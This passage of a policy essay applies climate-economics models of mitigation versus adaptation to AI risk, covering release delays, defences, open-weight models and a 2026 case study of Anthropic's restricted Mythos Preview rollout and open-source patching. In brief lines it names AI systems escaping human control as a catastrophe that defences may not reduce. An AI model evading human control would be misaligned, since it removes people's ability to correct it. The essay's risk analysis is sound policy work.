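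Despite the size of the second figure, emissions themselves rise by at most 11%, or 22% if the planner can also invest in research, because the planner never cuts them much in the first place. That is largely because of the assumed costs, which are $9 billion for a 6% cut in emissions and $2,112 billion for a 50% cut.

Bosello also raised each policy 10% above its optimal level and let the other adjust. Ten per cent more investment in adaptation reduced mitigation by 1% in 2000 and 7.3% in 2090, while ten per cent more mitigation reduced adaptation by less than 1%. Adaptation has the larger effect because it removes much of the damage that mitigation would have prevented. Mitigation does little about damage in the next few decades, so it hardly changes the need to adapt.

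In FEEM-RICE, emission cuts begin immediately, but few defences are built before 2040. By 2100, adaptation accounts for 94% of the reduction in damage. Cuts come first partly because the climate responds slowly, so they have to be made long before the damage they prevent. Defences work sooner and have little damage to prevent while warming is slight. They also compete with ordinary investment. Money spent on a sea wall in 2010 could have built a factory that produced goods for decades, while an emission cut reduces only that year's output.

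AD-WITCH, a model with twelve regions, includes both kinds of protection. In *Market and Policy Driven Adaptation to Climate Change*, Bosello, Carraro and De Cian (2012) use it to let a world planner choose mitigation and adaptation freely. The planner again starts with mitigation.

| | 2035 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in emissions, with both policies | 18.8% | 18.7% | 15.1% |
| Adaptation spending, with both policies | $2 billion | $78 billion | $2,838 billion |
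| Damage prevented by mitigation alone | $40 billion | $200 billion | $3,050 billion |
| Damage prevented by adaptation alone | under $5 billion | $100 billion | $7,920 billion |
| Damage prevented by both together | $40 billion | $230 billion | $8,230 billion |

In 2100, mitigation alone prevents about $3 trillion of damage, but adding it to adaptation prevents only $0.3 trillion more. Europe's dykes show the same pattern, but these results cover the whole world and many kinds of damage. Emissions are higher when the planner can adapt, though after 2050 they are still about 17% below their level without any policy. Mitigation has a milder effect on adaptation spending, which totals $7.2 trillion over the century, compared with $8.7 trillion when regions act separately and barely cut emissions.

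### Why the models disagree about timing

In AD-DICE, adaptation does most to reduce the cost of climate change until about 2100, and mitigation does most afterwards. In FEEM-RICE, mitigation does most at first and adaptation does most later. Bosello attributes the difference to how long defences last. If they pay for themselves within the decade, some are worth buying as soon as there is any damage, but if they tie up capital for much longer, the planner waits until the damage is large.

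According to the 2011 survey, higher damage shifts the balance towards mitigation in models where protection is temporary, and towards adaptation in models where it accumulates. So whether a more dangerous world should rely more on mitigation depends on the kind of protection available.

The discount rate matters even more. At 3%, the AD-WITCH planner uses adaptation to prevent 50% of the damage in 2100 and mitigation to prevent 9%. At 0.1%, adaptation prevents 27% and mitigation 45%. The two runs differ only in the discount rate. The lower rate gives more weight to people in the distant future, who gain the most from emission cuts.

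The discount rate would probably matter less for AI. At a constant rate of 3% a year, a dollar of damage 80 years away counts as 9 cents today, while a dollar of damage five years away counts as 86 cents. If the harm from releasing a model would come within a few years, discounting gives little reason to prefer adaptation to control.

All these results depend on old damage estimates. FEEM-RICE uses a damage function from 1996, and AD-DICE and AD-WITCH rely heavily on one that Nordhaus and a co-author published in 2000. These functions leave out most of the catastrophic risks that adaptation might not reduce. The direction of the results is more reliable than the percentages.

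### What happens when the target is fixed

The same team used AD-WITCH again in *Adaptation Can Help Mitigation* (Bosello, Carraro and De Cian, 2012). This time the planner looks for the cheapest way to keep greenhouse gases at the equivalent of 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide by the end of the century. The table gives the costs up to 2100 in trillions of dollars, discounted at 3%.

| | Adaptation only | Target only | Target and adaptation |
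|---|---|---|---|
| Mitigation spending | 0 | 29.6 | 32.3 |
| Adaptation spending | 7.4 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Remaining damage | 36.5 | 36.1 | 29.6 |
| Total | 43.9 | 65.7 | 65.4 |

The target halves adaptation spending, a much larger effect than in FEEM-RICE, where Bosello only slightly raised an already small amount of mitigation. Adaptation, however, raises mitigation spending by 9%. According to the paper, people who can adapt will tolerate more emissions, so meeting the same target takes more effort.

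In 2030 the planner spends $1,149 billion on mitigation and $6 billion on adaptation. The paper concludes that the possibility of adapting "does not justify postponing mitigation". But the target is fixed, so the planner cannot choose a weaker target when adaptation improves, which is the main way that crowding out would occur. The result supports only the claim that a world already committed to the target should start cutting emissions at once.

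The paper also says that adaptation lowers the cost of reaching the target, but this is true only of the total cost, including the remaining damage, which falls by just 0.4%. The table shows that mitigation itself gets more expensive. For the richer countries of the OECD, the total rises from $24.5 trillion to $26.8 trillion.

By this accounting, the world would do better up to 2100 with adaptation and no target. The case for the target must therefore rest on benefits after 2100 or on the risk of catastrophe, and the authors do cite that risk. In their 2011 survey, they mention their earlier suggestion to set mitigation separately as a precaution and then use adaptation for the remaining damage.

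The runs without a fixed target are better evidence about whether adaptation delays mitigation. They favour early mitigation, but mitigation can start early and still be smaller, and in FEEM-RICE adaptation makes the first emissions cuts a quarter smaller. The survey also describes a model by Bahn, Chesney and Gheyssens in which very effective adaptation delays the move to a cleaner economy.

For AI, a fixed target might be a law against publishing the weights of any model that would substantially help someone make a virus. If a government passed such a law and then paid for vaccines and DNA screening, the spending could not loosen the control while the law stood. Crowding out could still happen if the promise of better defences persuaded the legislature to choose a higher threshold, either when it wrote the law or when it later reviewed it.

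### Why the modellers write "strategic complements"

Bosello reports the 80% fall in emission cuts but also calls adaptation and mitigation "strategic complements" in the same paper. *Adaptation Can Help Mitigation* calls them "complements rather than substitutes". *Market and Policy Driven Adaptation to Climate Change* puts the title "Strategic complementarity between adaptation and mitigation" above figures in which the two together prevent $2.7 trillion less damage in 2100 than the sum of their separate effects.

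The survey calls mitigation and adaptation "strategic complements" in the sense that the best plan in these models uses both. A planner with two instruments can do no worse than a planner with one, and many pairs of substitutes are also best used together. In game theory, the term usually means that more of one action raises the best level of the other, but in the model runs it lowers it. De Bruin and colleagues describe the same pattern more clearly when they call the two "policy substitutes" and add that the best policy still includes both.

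The Italian team states openly in its papers that adaptation reduces the benefit of mitigation. But someone who reads only the conclusions could easily think that better adaptation strengthens the case for emission cuts, and then apply that belief to AI.

### What a model for AI would need

An AI version of these climate models would need a damage function, a cost of control and a rate at which society builds defences. In the previous section, the model of open-weight release covers part of this for a choice between release policies, and the model of cyber defences covers part of it for a single firm.

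The damage function is the hardest part to apply to AI. Climate models can use the average temperature as a measure of the danger to everyone. AI has no similar measure, because an AI model that helps with fraud may be no use for making a virus, and the harm depends on who has the model. A modeller would need a separate function for each danger, giving both the gross damage and the share that defences remove.

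Even after decades of research, climate economists had trouble estimating the share of damage that adaptation can remove. In the FEEM-RICE model, Bosello assumed that it could remove at most 70% by 2110, guided by studies of agriculture in which the share ranged from 40% to 98%. Bosello admitted that a wide range of assumptions could be "(un)justified". Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence about most resilience measures for AI, so a single figure for all AI dangers would be a guess.

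The cost of control may be easier to estimate for mild measures than for strict ones. A company can see how many honest customers it turns away when it tightens its rules. Estimating what the world would lose if nobody released a powerful open-weight model for five years is much harder, because most of the loss would be uses that nobody has thought of yet. The cost of strict measures could still determine the result, as it does in FEEM-RICE, where the high cost of deep emissions cuts keeps mitigation small.

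The modeller would also have to know how fast defences wear out. Suppose a country wants to maintain defences worth $100 million. If they lose 5% of their value a year, as a dyke might, upkeep costs $5 million a year. If attackers find a way round half of them every year, upkeep costs $50 million. Repairing a flaw in a program may protect its users permanently, but a filter trained on last year's fraudulent emails may soon be useless. Defences that wear out quickly displace less control, because they cost more for the same protection.

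*Economic Aspects of Adaptation to Climate Change*, an OECD paper that uses AD-DICE and a regional version of it, finds that adaptation and mitigation can each partly make up for a shortfall in the other, so good adaptation matters most when mitigation is too weak. This result is useful even without AI data, and it supports Bernardi and colleagues' argument for adapting more as controls on AI become less feasible.

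The order of the two policies may not carry over to AI. In the climate models, mitigation starts first because it takes longer to work than adaptation. If a company keeps an AI model on its own servers, controls work faster than adaptation. The company can cut off a dangerous user the same day, while hospitals may take years to replace insecure software, so adaptation needs to start earlier. Open weights are closer to the climate case because nobody can recall them after release. Controls on them have to come before release, even if the harm would come much later.

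## When limits on release give defences time to work

The planner in the earlier examples assumes that mitigation and adaptation have separate costs. Emission cuts prevent damage, but they do not make a dyke cheaper to build. Ingham and colleagues found that the two are complements in a special case where this assumption fails. That case may be more common for AI, because limiting the release of a model also gives everyone else more time to prepare for it.

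### When mitigation makes adaptation cheaper

Slower warming can reduce the cost of adapting. If the sea rises half as far, a town can build a lower wall, and farmers who have 40 years to change crops can wait until their old machines wear out. To add this to the planner's problem, let each unit of mitigation take k off the cost parameter for adaptation, so that cₐ = c − km. The planner now minimises

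D(1 − m)(1 − a) + cₘm²/2 + (c − km)a²/2,

and the mitigation equation becomes

cₘm = D(1 − a) + ka²/2.

As before, the term D(1 − a) shrinks as adaptation improves. The new term, ka²/2, is the saving on adaptation. It grows as adaptation improves, because a planner who buys more adaptation saves more from a lower price.

If D = 1, cₘ = 2 and k = 2, the equation is 2m = 1 − a + a². The best m is 1/2 when there is no adaptation. It falls to 3/8 when adaptation prevents half of the remaining damage, then rises back towards 1/2 as protection becomes nearly complete. The two policies are therefore substitutes until adaptation reaches that halfway point, where ka = D, and complements beyond it.

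This happens only if the link between the costs is strong. With c = 2 and k = 2, raising m from 0 to 1/2 halves the cost parameter for adaptation. If k is only 1, the same increase in mitigation reduces it by a quarter, and the two policies remain substitutes at every level of adaptation short of complete protection.

Mitigation can also make the same spending on adaptation more effective. Yohe and Strzepek (2007), in *Adaptation and mitigation as complementary tools*, studied this for floods on the Ganges and the Brahmaputra. They fed projections of rainfall and temperature into a river model that includes snowmelt, then used the peak flows to estimate how often floods of different sizes would occur and how much of Bangladesh they would cover. By their formula, doubling the peak flow floods about three million more hectares. They then examined how much emission cuts and flood protection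 reduce the chance of crossing a critical threshold, beyond which people could no longer tolerate the climate.

How emission cuts affect flood protection depends on how the climate changes. If the effects are smooth and manageable, emission cuts make protection better at keeping the region below the threshold. If the effects vary over time, emission cuts can make protection less productive in some periods. In the most extreme futures, protection may fail entirely, however much emissions are cut.

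A threshold can reverse the usual result. Suppose a district expects ten large floods in a century and raises its embankment. Without emission cuts, eight would be too high for the embankment, so it stops two. With emission cuts, only three would be too high, so it stops seven. An embankment stops floods up to a certain height and little above it, whereas the security software in the earlier example stopped a fixed share of attacks. The embankment is therefore worth more when emission cuts keep more floods below that height. If all ten floods would overtop it even with emission cuts, it is worth nothing either way.

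In *Synthesizing GHG Stabilization with Impacts and Adaptation*, an early presentation of this research, Yohe (2004) wrote that thinking of both policies as ways to reduce risk "makes them complements rather than substitutes". The later paper is rightly more careful, concluding that the degree of complementarity is an empirical question whose answer varies from place to place. It also describes adaptation only by the protection it would give, without assessing particular projects. The study is therefore good evidence that mitigation can make adaptation more effective, but it does not show how much of either a planner should fund.

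Some defences against AI have a similar limit. A hospital's security staff may be able to investigate 20 suspicious events a day. If criminals with a new model cause 200, the staff will miss most of them, and hiring one more person will hardly help. A control that cut the number to 25 would make that extra person much more useful.

### Keeping a capability from spreading, or delaying it

In AI policy, the main argument about time is between people who want to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading and people who expect them to spread anyway. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want states to keep AI that could help make bioweapons or attack vital infrastructure away from "rogue actors" (terrorist groups and small pariah states). They model this on the controls that keep nuclear and chemical weapons from spreading. Governments would track high-end AI chips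 and stop smugglers, AI companies would protect the trained parameters of their best models from theft, and safeguards would detect and block malicious use.

Toner accepts that such attacks are a serious danger and that society cannot yet reliably prevent them, but argues that a permanent ban on access would fail. Training the world's best model keeps getting more expensive, but any given level of performance soon becomes cheap, as GPT-3's did. Regulators need to watch only a few very large projects if a policy targets the frontier. If it targets a fixed capability, such as helping a novice to make smallpox, they have to watch more and more people as that capability gets cheaper.

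Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium. Toner asks what would have happened if a nuclear weapon had needed less and less uranium every year. Inspectors could have started by watching a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have had to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Toner says that a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

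Toner therefore favours a limited delay to lengthen the adaptation buffer, and a large effort to build defences in that time. Better forecasts would also lengthen the buffer, so they could replace some of the delay. If companies can tell a year in advance that a model will help novices make viruses, governments can start buying vaccines a year earlier, without restricting anyone's access.

On this argument, defences complement a short delay but substitute for a permanent limit. If nobody prepares during a delay, it only postpones the attacks, so a delay is more valuable when people can use the time to build defences. Once they have done so, there is less reason to keep the limit.

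Toner admits that the plan may fail. The buffer may be too short, several dangers may arrive at once, or somebody may find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. The argument also covers only misuse by people, not AI systems that escape human control. It is compatible with some of the measures that Hendrycks and colleagues propose. Export controls on chips, for example, can limit how many countries or companies are able to train the largest models, even though they cannot stop someone from running a small one.

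### A race to repair 10,000 systems

Suppose a new AI model can break into 10,000 computer systems, and its developer lets defenders use it before anyone else. If they repair 200 systems a week, each extra week before wider release protects 200 more, until they finish in week 50. If they repair 400 a week, each extra week protects 400 more, but only until week 25. Faster repair therefore makes extra weeks of delay more valuable at first, but they stop being useful sooner.

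Delay also postpones harm, and faster repair makes postponement less valuable because fewer systems are still in danger. To compare the two effects, suppose that attackers break into every unrepaired system as soon as the model is public, at a cost of $10,000 each. Each of these systems then loses another $500 a week until somebody repairs it, and repairs continue at the same speed as before. If r is the number of repairs a week and the delay has already lasted T weeks, one more week saves

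$10,000 × r + $500 × (10,000 − rT),

as long as some systems still need repair. The first part is the saving on systems that defenders repair before the attackers arrive. The second part is a week of continuing losses on the systems still exposed.

| Delay so far | Value of another week at 200 repairs a week | Value of another week at 400 repairs a week |
|---|---|---|
| 0 weeks | $7.0 million | $9.0 million |
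| 10 weeks | $6.0 million | $7.0 million |
| 20 weeks | $5.0 million | $5.0 million |
| 24 weeks | $4.6 million | $4.2 million |
| 30 weeks | $4.0 million | 0 |

Faster repair makes another week of delay more valuable up to week 20 and less valuable afterwards. The turning point is the loss at release divided by the weekly loss, here $10,000 ÷ $500, or 20 weeks. If most of the harm comes at release, the turning point comes late, or not at all before the repairs are complete. If all the harm builds up slowly, faster repair makes delay less valuable from the start.

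Restricting the model also harms honest users, who have to wait for it. The planner should end the delay when another week would do more harm than it prevents. The next table gives the best delay for two possible levels of harm to these users.

| Repairs a week | Best delay if restriction costs $6 million a week | Best delay if restriction costs $3 million a week |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Indefinite |
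| 200 | 10 weeks | 40 weeks |
| 400 | 15 weeks | 25 weeks |
| 1,000 | 10 weeks | 10 weeks |

When restriction is expensive, delay and repair are complements until repair becomes very fast. With no repairs under way, the planner would release the model at once, but moderately fast repair makes a delay worthwhile. At 1,000 repairs a week the delay shortens again, because the work is finished in ten weeks. When restriction is cheap, delay and repair are substitutes at every repair speed. The planner would wait a long time even without repairs, and faster repair shortens the wait.

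In the first case in the lower-cost column, defences are useless and limits are cheap, so the planner keeps the model restricted for good. This is close to the position of Hendrycks and colleagues. Toner objects that such limits would not stay cheap or effective, because other developers would soon be able to offer the same capability. If one of them is sure to do so in week 12, delaying release beyond 12 weeks adds no protection. Defenders who need more time than that would have to make repairs faster or start earlier.

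The example also assumes that restricting the model does not slow the repairs. But some people who need the model to find flaws in their own systems will not be able to get it. If the limit slows their work enough, delaying release for longer could leave more systems exposed, and defence would be a reason to release the model more widely.

### Nine weeks with Claude Mythos Preview

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic tried something close to this plan. Its model Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing exploits, the code that uses a flaw to break in. On 7 April, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would not make the model generally available. It gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It expected other developers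 to have similar models before long and wanted defenders to use the time until then.

The company extended access to about 150 more organisations on 2 June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), safeguards send questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Opus 4.8. Selected users could use the new model without some of those safeguards, under the name Mythos.

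The public therefore waited nine weeks for a Mythos-class model. In June the control on its hacking abilities changed from a closed list of users to safeguards for the public and special access for some defenders. In October Anthropic reorganised that access into three tiers, for which security professionals can apply. The buffer against cyberattacks could last as long as the safeguards held and nobody else offered an equally good model without them.

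Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives some idea of how much time limits on release might give defences. Epoch combined about 15 tests, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's rival model, GPT-5.5, was about three months ahead. If the best models from other developers had followed the trend, they would have matched Mythos Preview in about November 2026.

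Open-weight models would normally reach the same capabilities later, since Toner puts their lag behind the frontier at months or years. But the lag can vary widely between skills. Epoch AI mentions a claim by AISLE, a security start-up, that some small open models could already recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to show what Mythos Preview could do. The buffer may therefore have been very short for recognising flaws, which is one part of an attacker's work.

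The review found that Mythos Preview was a clear advance in writing exploits, but it did not establish how much better the model was at finding flaws on a given budget. Companies found many more flaws, but they were also spending much more on looking for them. Other AI scanners had already checked the code of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. When Mythos Preview checked it, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

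Attackers need working exploits, and Mythos Preview was furthest ahead of other models at writing them. Defenders mostly need to find and repair flaws, and they could have done much of that with models already on sale. Access to Mythos Preview still helped them, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and saves people from checking false alarms. But the delay in wider release was valuable more for keeping exploit-writing from attackers than for giving defenders early access.

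### How fast defenders made repairs

The best public figures are for open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scans this software with its models, reports flaws to the maintainers and publishes the number of reports and patches. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the totals for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for 2 November.

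| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers patched 532 flaws in just over 23 weeks, or about 23 a week, while receiving about 150 new reports a week. The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled. At 23 patches a week, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if no more reports arrived.

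Other counts look worse. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that maintainers had received. These figures come from *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted only 15 new fixes between September and November.

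The two counts differ because VulnCheck used the status of each entry in Anthropic's public ledger. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the counts, points out that Anthropic's total of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report. Over roughly two months, that total rose by 208 while the ledger gained 15. The larger figure is probably the better measure of how many flaws have been fixed, though Anthropic relies partly on its own AI to find patches that maintainers release unannounced.

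The backlog is also less alarming than its size suggests, because not every report describes a real danger. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside check, in many cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. By November, the curl project had assessed 25 of 34 such reports, rejecting 19 and rating the other six as minor. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same flaws.

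However, many real flaws had not reached a maintainer. Outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 by November, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers through that route. Some of the rest were duplicates, and others may have gone to maintainers directly. But Anthropic says it still has many confirmed flaws that it lacks the capacity to report. Waiting is risky here too, because somebody else may find the same flaw. Garrity identified 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic's report arrived.

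The shortage of people was already clear during the nine weeks. In its May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly. The software industry usually gives maintainers 90 days before it makes a flaw public. A flaw reported on the day Glasswing began would not have reached that deadline until July, almost four weeks after Fable 5 came out.

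A longer delay would have achieved little for open-source software at the existing speed of repair. At 23 patches a week, an extra three months would have produced about 300 more patches, against a backlog of thousands. More maintainers would have made each week of delay more valuable, as in the early part of the repair example. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview and donated $4 million to open-source organisations. Partners can use the credits to find flaws and write patches, but the credits do not pay volunteers to review those patches.

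AI may not remove this bottleneck soon. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 to patch six serious flaws under a range of conditions. They counted a patch as a success only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw and did not wrongly change the program's behaviour. Both models had low success rates, often blocking only some of the exploits or writing code that passed the tests without fixing the underlying cause. Six difficult flaws are a small sample, and newer models may do better. For now, it seems safer to treat AI patches as drafts that a skilled engineer has to check.

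Companies that repaired their own software moved much faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, put over five times as many patches as usual into one release. KIberblick notes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can patch their own products without an entry in Anthropic's ledger, so most of this work is missing from the open-source figures.

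In a separate analysis, Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 large software companies and projects disclosed each month. The June total was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before the announcement of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI thinks AI made flaws easier to find, but says greater interest in looking for them may explain part of the rise.

Some defenders used the delay, especially large companies with paid engineers and control over their own code. But some of the rapid repair did not depend on restricted access. In May Anthropic reported that customers had used Opus 4.7, a model already on sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, or about 700 a week, thirty times the open-source rate. The organisation of the work therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as having the newest model.

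A patch also protects only the people who install it. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainer releases the fix, even if thousands of companies are still running the old version. The 10,000 systems in the repair example are therefore closer to installed copies than to flaws in the original code. Users could patch every copy within a week or leave half of them exposed for years, and the public totals do not show which.

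### Did better defences shorten the delay?

Anthropic's public statements give little sign that it released the model earlier because repairs were going well, as it would have if defences had displaced the control. In April and again in May, the company wrote that it needed better safeguards before it could release a Mythos-class model to everyone. It did not say how many flaws had to be repaired first. When Fable 5 came out, the latest public figures showed patches for only 97 of the 1,596 reported open-source flaws.

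The safeguards were themselves a control, so in June Anthropic mainly replaced one control with another. Glasswing may still have made the company or its critics more comfortable with the release, but the published record doesn't show whether it did, or whether Anthropic would have waited longer if it had spent nothing on defence. In the repair example, the length of the wait depends on the cost of restriction. A planner with no defenders to help would release the model at once if that cost were high, but would hold it back for longer if the cost were lower.

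Evidence about harm is just as hard to interpret. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, linked 442 of the 93,450 flaws catalogued in 2026 to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of those. It takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But attackers usually ignore most flaws, and nobody can tell from the count alone whether the other 440 were harmless or maintainers repaired them in time.

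Sceptics also pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests, yet OpenAI had released it without a cyber catastrophe. Epoch AI explains that some of those tests used an early version of Mythos Preview and that others were too easy to separate the best models. The version that partners received in April was much better at writing exploits. The release of GPT-5.5 is therefore weak evidence about what an unrestricted release of Mythos Preview would have done.

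A useful comparison would need two similar groups of organisations, one with early access and one without, and a record of how quickly each repaired its software and how often attackers got in. Anthropic nearly created such groups by accident. About 50 organisations had Mythos Preview from April and about 150 more joined in June, so a researcher could check whether repairs sped up two months earlier in the first group than in the second. But the groups differed, since Anthropic chose some of the largest technology companies first. The researcher would also need repair dates from the companies themselves, because the public ledger covers only open-source software.

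## Harms that adaptation does not reduce

Adaptation and control are substitutes for a given harm only if adaptation lowers its marginal damage. Adaptation works well against software flaws because engineers can repair them. But if no defence would reduce a harm, cheaper defences give the planner no reason to relax the controls that prevent it.

A single control often guards against several harms, and adaptation may reduce only some of them. To allow for this, add a second harm, H, to the planner's problem. Control prevents the same share of it, m, but adaptation prevents none. The planner now minimises

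D(1 − m)(1 − a) + H(1 − m) + cₘm²/2 + cₐa²/2,

and the mitigation equation becomes

cₘm = D(1 − a) + H.

The table shows what happens when D = 1, cₘ = 2 and cheaper defences reduce cₐ from 2 to 1.25, as before.

| Size of the second harm, H | Best m before | Best m after | Fall in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2/3 | 7/12 | 12.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | None |

Adding a second harm that adaptation does not reduce, half as large as the first, cuts the displacement of control from a half to an eighth. If the two harms are equally large, the planner prevents all harm through control, whatever the price of adaptation.

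### When adaptation stops working

Warren and colleagues, in a study for the British government, asked whether adaptation in a world 3°C warmer could reduce the damage to the level of a 2°C world. They concluded that it could not do so "in a predictable and reliably quantifiable way". Adaptation happens locally or nationally, and its cost and feasibility vary widely between regions and industries. Some of its limits are physical and fixed, while others are hard to measure because they depend on money or on what a society will accept. Even if cheaper adaptation gives the planner a reason to mitigate less, nobody can reliably estimate by how much.

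The UN Environment Programme's *Adaptation Gap Report 2022* calls for strong mitigation as well as adaptation to avoid "hard adaptation limits". *Mitigation and adaptation are not enough* (Ayong Le Kama and Pommeret, 2015) models such a limit as a level of pollution above which adaptation has no effect. In the model, one country divides a fixed income between mitigation and adaptation while the rest of the world also emits. When emissions elsewhere are higher, the country spends less on mitigation and more on adaptation, even though those emissions bring pollution closer to the limit.

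If pollution would otherwise settle above the limit, the country cannot avoid crossing the limit, even if it knows exactly where it is. Beyond that point its dykes prevent nothing, so it stops paying for them. This result depends on emissions elsewhere being so high that the country could not stabilise pollution even by spending its whole income. When Ayong Le Kama and Pommeret let the country pay for emission cuts abroad, it can stay below the limit if those cuts are effective enough. A country that restricts its own open-weight models has a similar problem if foreign developers publish equivalent ones.

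### Two assumptions about catastrophes

How much adaptation displaces mitigation also depends on whether it can make a catastrophe less severe. Bosello, De Cian and Ferranna (2014), in *Catastrophic risk, precautionary abatement, and adaptation transfers*, assume that it cannot. They add a possible catastrophe to AD-WITCH, the climate model with twelve regions, and let each region act in its own interest. Expected damage is

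(1 − p) × S ÷ (1 + A) + p × C,

where S is the ordinary damage from warming, A is adaptation, C is the damage from a catastrophe and p is its probability. A catastrophe costs each region 25% of its output. Its probability rises with temperature and reaches 16% at 3°C. Adaptation appears only in the first term, so only emission cuts can reduce the risk of catastrophe.

When the regions do not take the catastrophe into account, adaptation reduces total emission cuts over the century by 48%. Those cuts are small even without adaptation, because each region leaves most of the cutting to the others. When the regions do take the catastrophe into account, they cut emissions much more, and adaptation reduces the cuts by only 1%. Carbon dioxide emissions in 2100 are then 58 billion tonnes instead of 84 billion. If the catastrophe is more likely than in the main runs, adaptation reduces the cuts by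 almost nothing.

In the formula, adaptation even slightly increases the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe. Suppose damage is 25% of output in a catastrophe and 4% otherwise. Avoiding the catastrophe then saves 21% of output. If adaptation halves only the ordinary damage, avoiding the catastrophe saves 23%, because the economy has more output to lose.

Tsur and Zemel (2015), in *Policy tradeoffs under risk of abrupt climate change*, make the opposite assumption. In their model, catastrophes can happen repeatedly and become more frequent as greenhouse gases accumulate, but defences built in advance reduce the damage each time. They compare these defences to insurance, which weakens the incentive to mitigate. By the formula in their numerical example, the best long-run stock of greenhouse gases is 75 units without defences and 106 with the best level of defences. With no mitigation, the stock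 would be 200.

On this second assumption, adaptation can matter more when most of the damage is catastrophic and countries are unlikely to cooperate. A country acting alone can reduce its own losses from a catastrophe but has little influence on the odds of one. Mitigation also loses some of its advantage because it has less everyday damage to prevent.

Both papers assume, rather than test, whether defences work in a catastrophe, and Tsur and Zemel chose their numbers only to illustrate the method. Neither result therefore establishes how much a planner should rely on adaptation to AI catastrophes in general. Tsur and Zemel's assumption that defences reduce the damage fits a pandemic, which a vaccine can make smaller. If people lost control of AI systems for good, Bosello and colleagues' assumption that defences do not help would be closer.

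### Decisions that nobody can undo

Nobody can recall a model's weights once a developer has published them. Waiting therefore has a value of its own, because the developer can still publish later.

Suppose a company can publish a model now or test it for a year first. Without attacks, publication is worth $11 billion to society now, or $10 billion after the delay. There is a 10% chance that the published model would enable attacks costing $80 billion, and the tests would settle whether it would. Publishing now is worthwhile, with an average value of $3 billion ($11 billion less 10% of $80 billion). Waiting is worth more, $9 billion on average, because the company can keep the model closed if the tests find the danger, and there is a 90% chance that they find none and society gains $10 billion. The difference of $6 billion is the value of waiting. Economists call the opportunity to wait a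 real option, after the financial option that lets an investor decide later whether to buy a share at a fixed price.

Adaptation can reduce the value of waiting. If defences halved the cost of the attacks, publishing now would be worth $7 billion, still less than waiting. The two would be equal only if defences prevented three quarters of the cost. If defences could not reduce the cost at all, the value of waiting would remain $6 billion whatever the country spent on them. Waiting has this value only if the tests are reliable and nobody else publishes an equally capable model in the meantime.

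Irreversibility gives climate policymakers reasons both to act early and to wait. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, which favours early cuts, but a country cannot recover the money it spends on a new power system, which favours waiting for better information. Glanemann (2014), in *The Optimal Climate Policy of Mitigation and Adaptation*, models a policymaker who faces both pressures while the cost of climate damage fluctuates at random. The policymaker can build defences in small steps and can commit once to a lower emissions path, but cannot recover either investment.

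In this model, uncertainty delays both policies, but it delays mitigation more because mitigation requires a large commitment whose benefits come late. In a poorly protected economy, the policymaker therefore adapts first. The opportunity to build more defences delays mitigation, but existing defences hardly affect it, because they wear out at 7.5% a year and many are gone before most of the benefits of mitigation arrive.

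For AI, this suggests that the prospect of future defences could displace a control even when existing defences would not. If the harm were expected within a year or two, existing defences would matter more than they do in Glanemann's model. The model also includes only gradual damage and no catastrophe that defences cannot reduce. Glanemann warns that estimates of the costs and benefits of adaptation are poor.

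Adaptation can affect the value of waiting in another way, by making future damage less variable. Strand (2011), in *Implications of a lowered damage trajectory for mitigation*, examines this for a single, all-or-nothing decision to mitigate. Lower expected damage is a reason not to mitigate. Less variable damage is a reason to decide sooner, because waiting reveals less. (The paper's abstract gives these two effects the other way round, but its conclusions make sense only in this order.)

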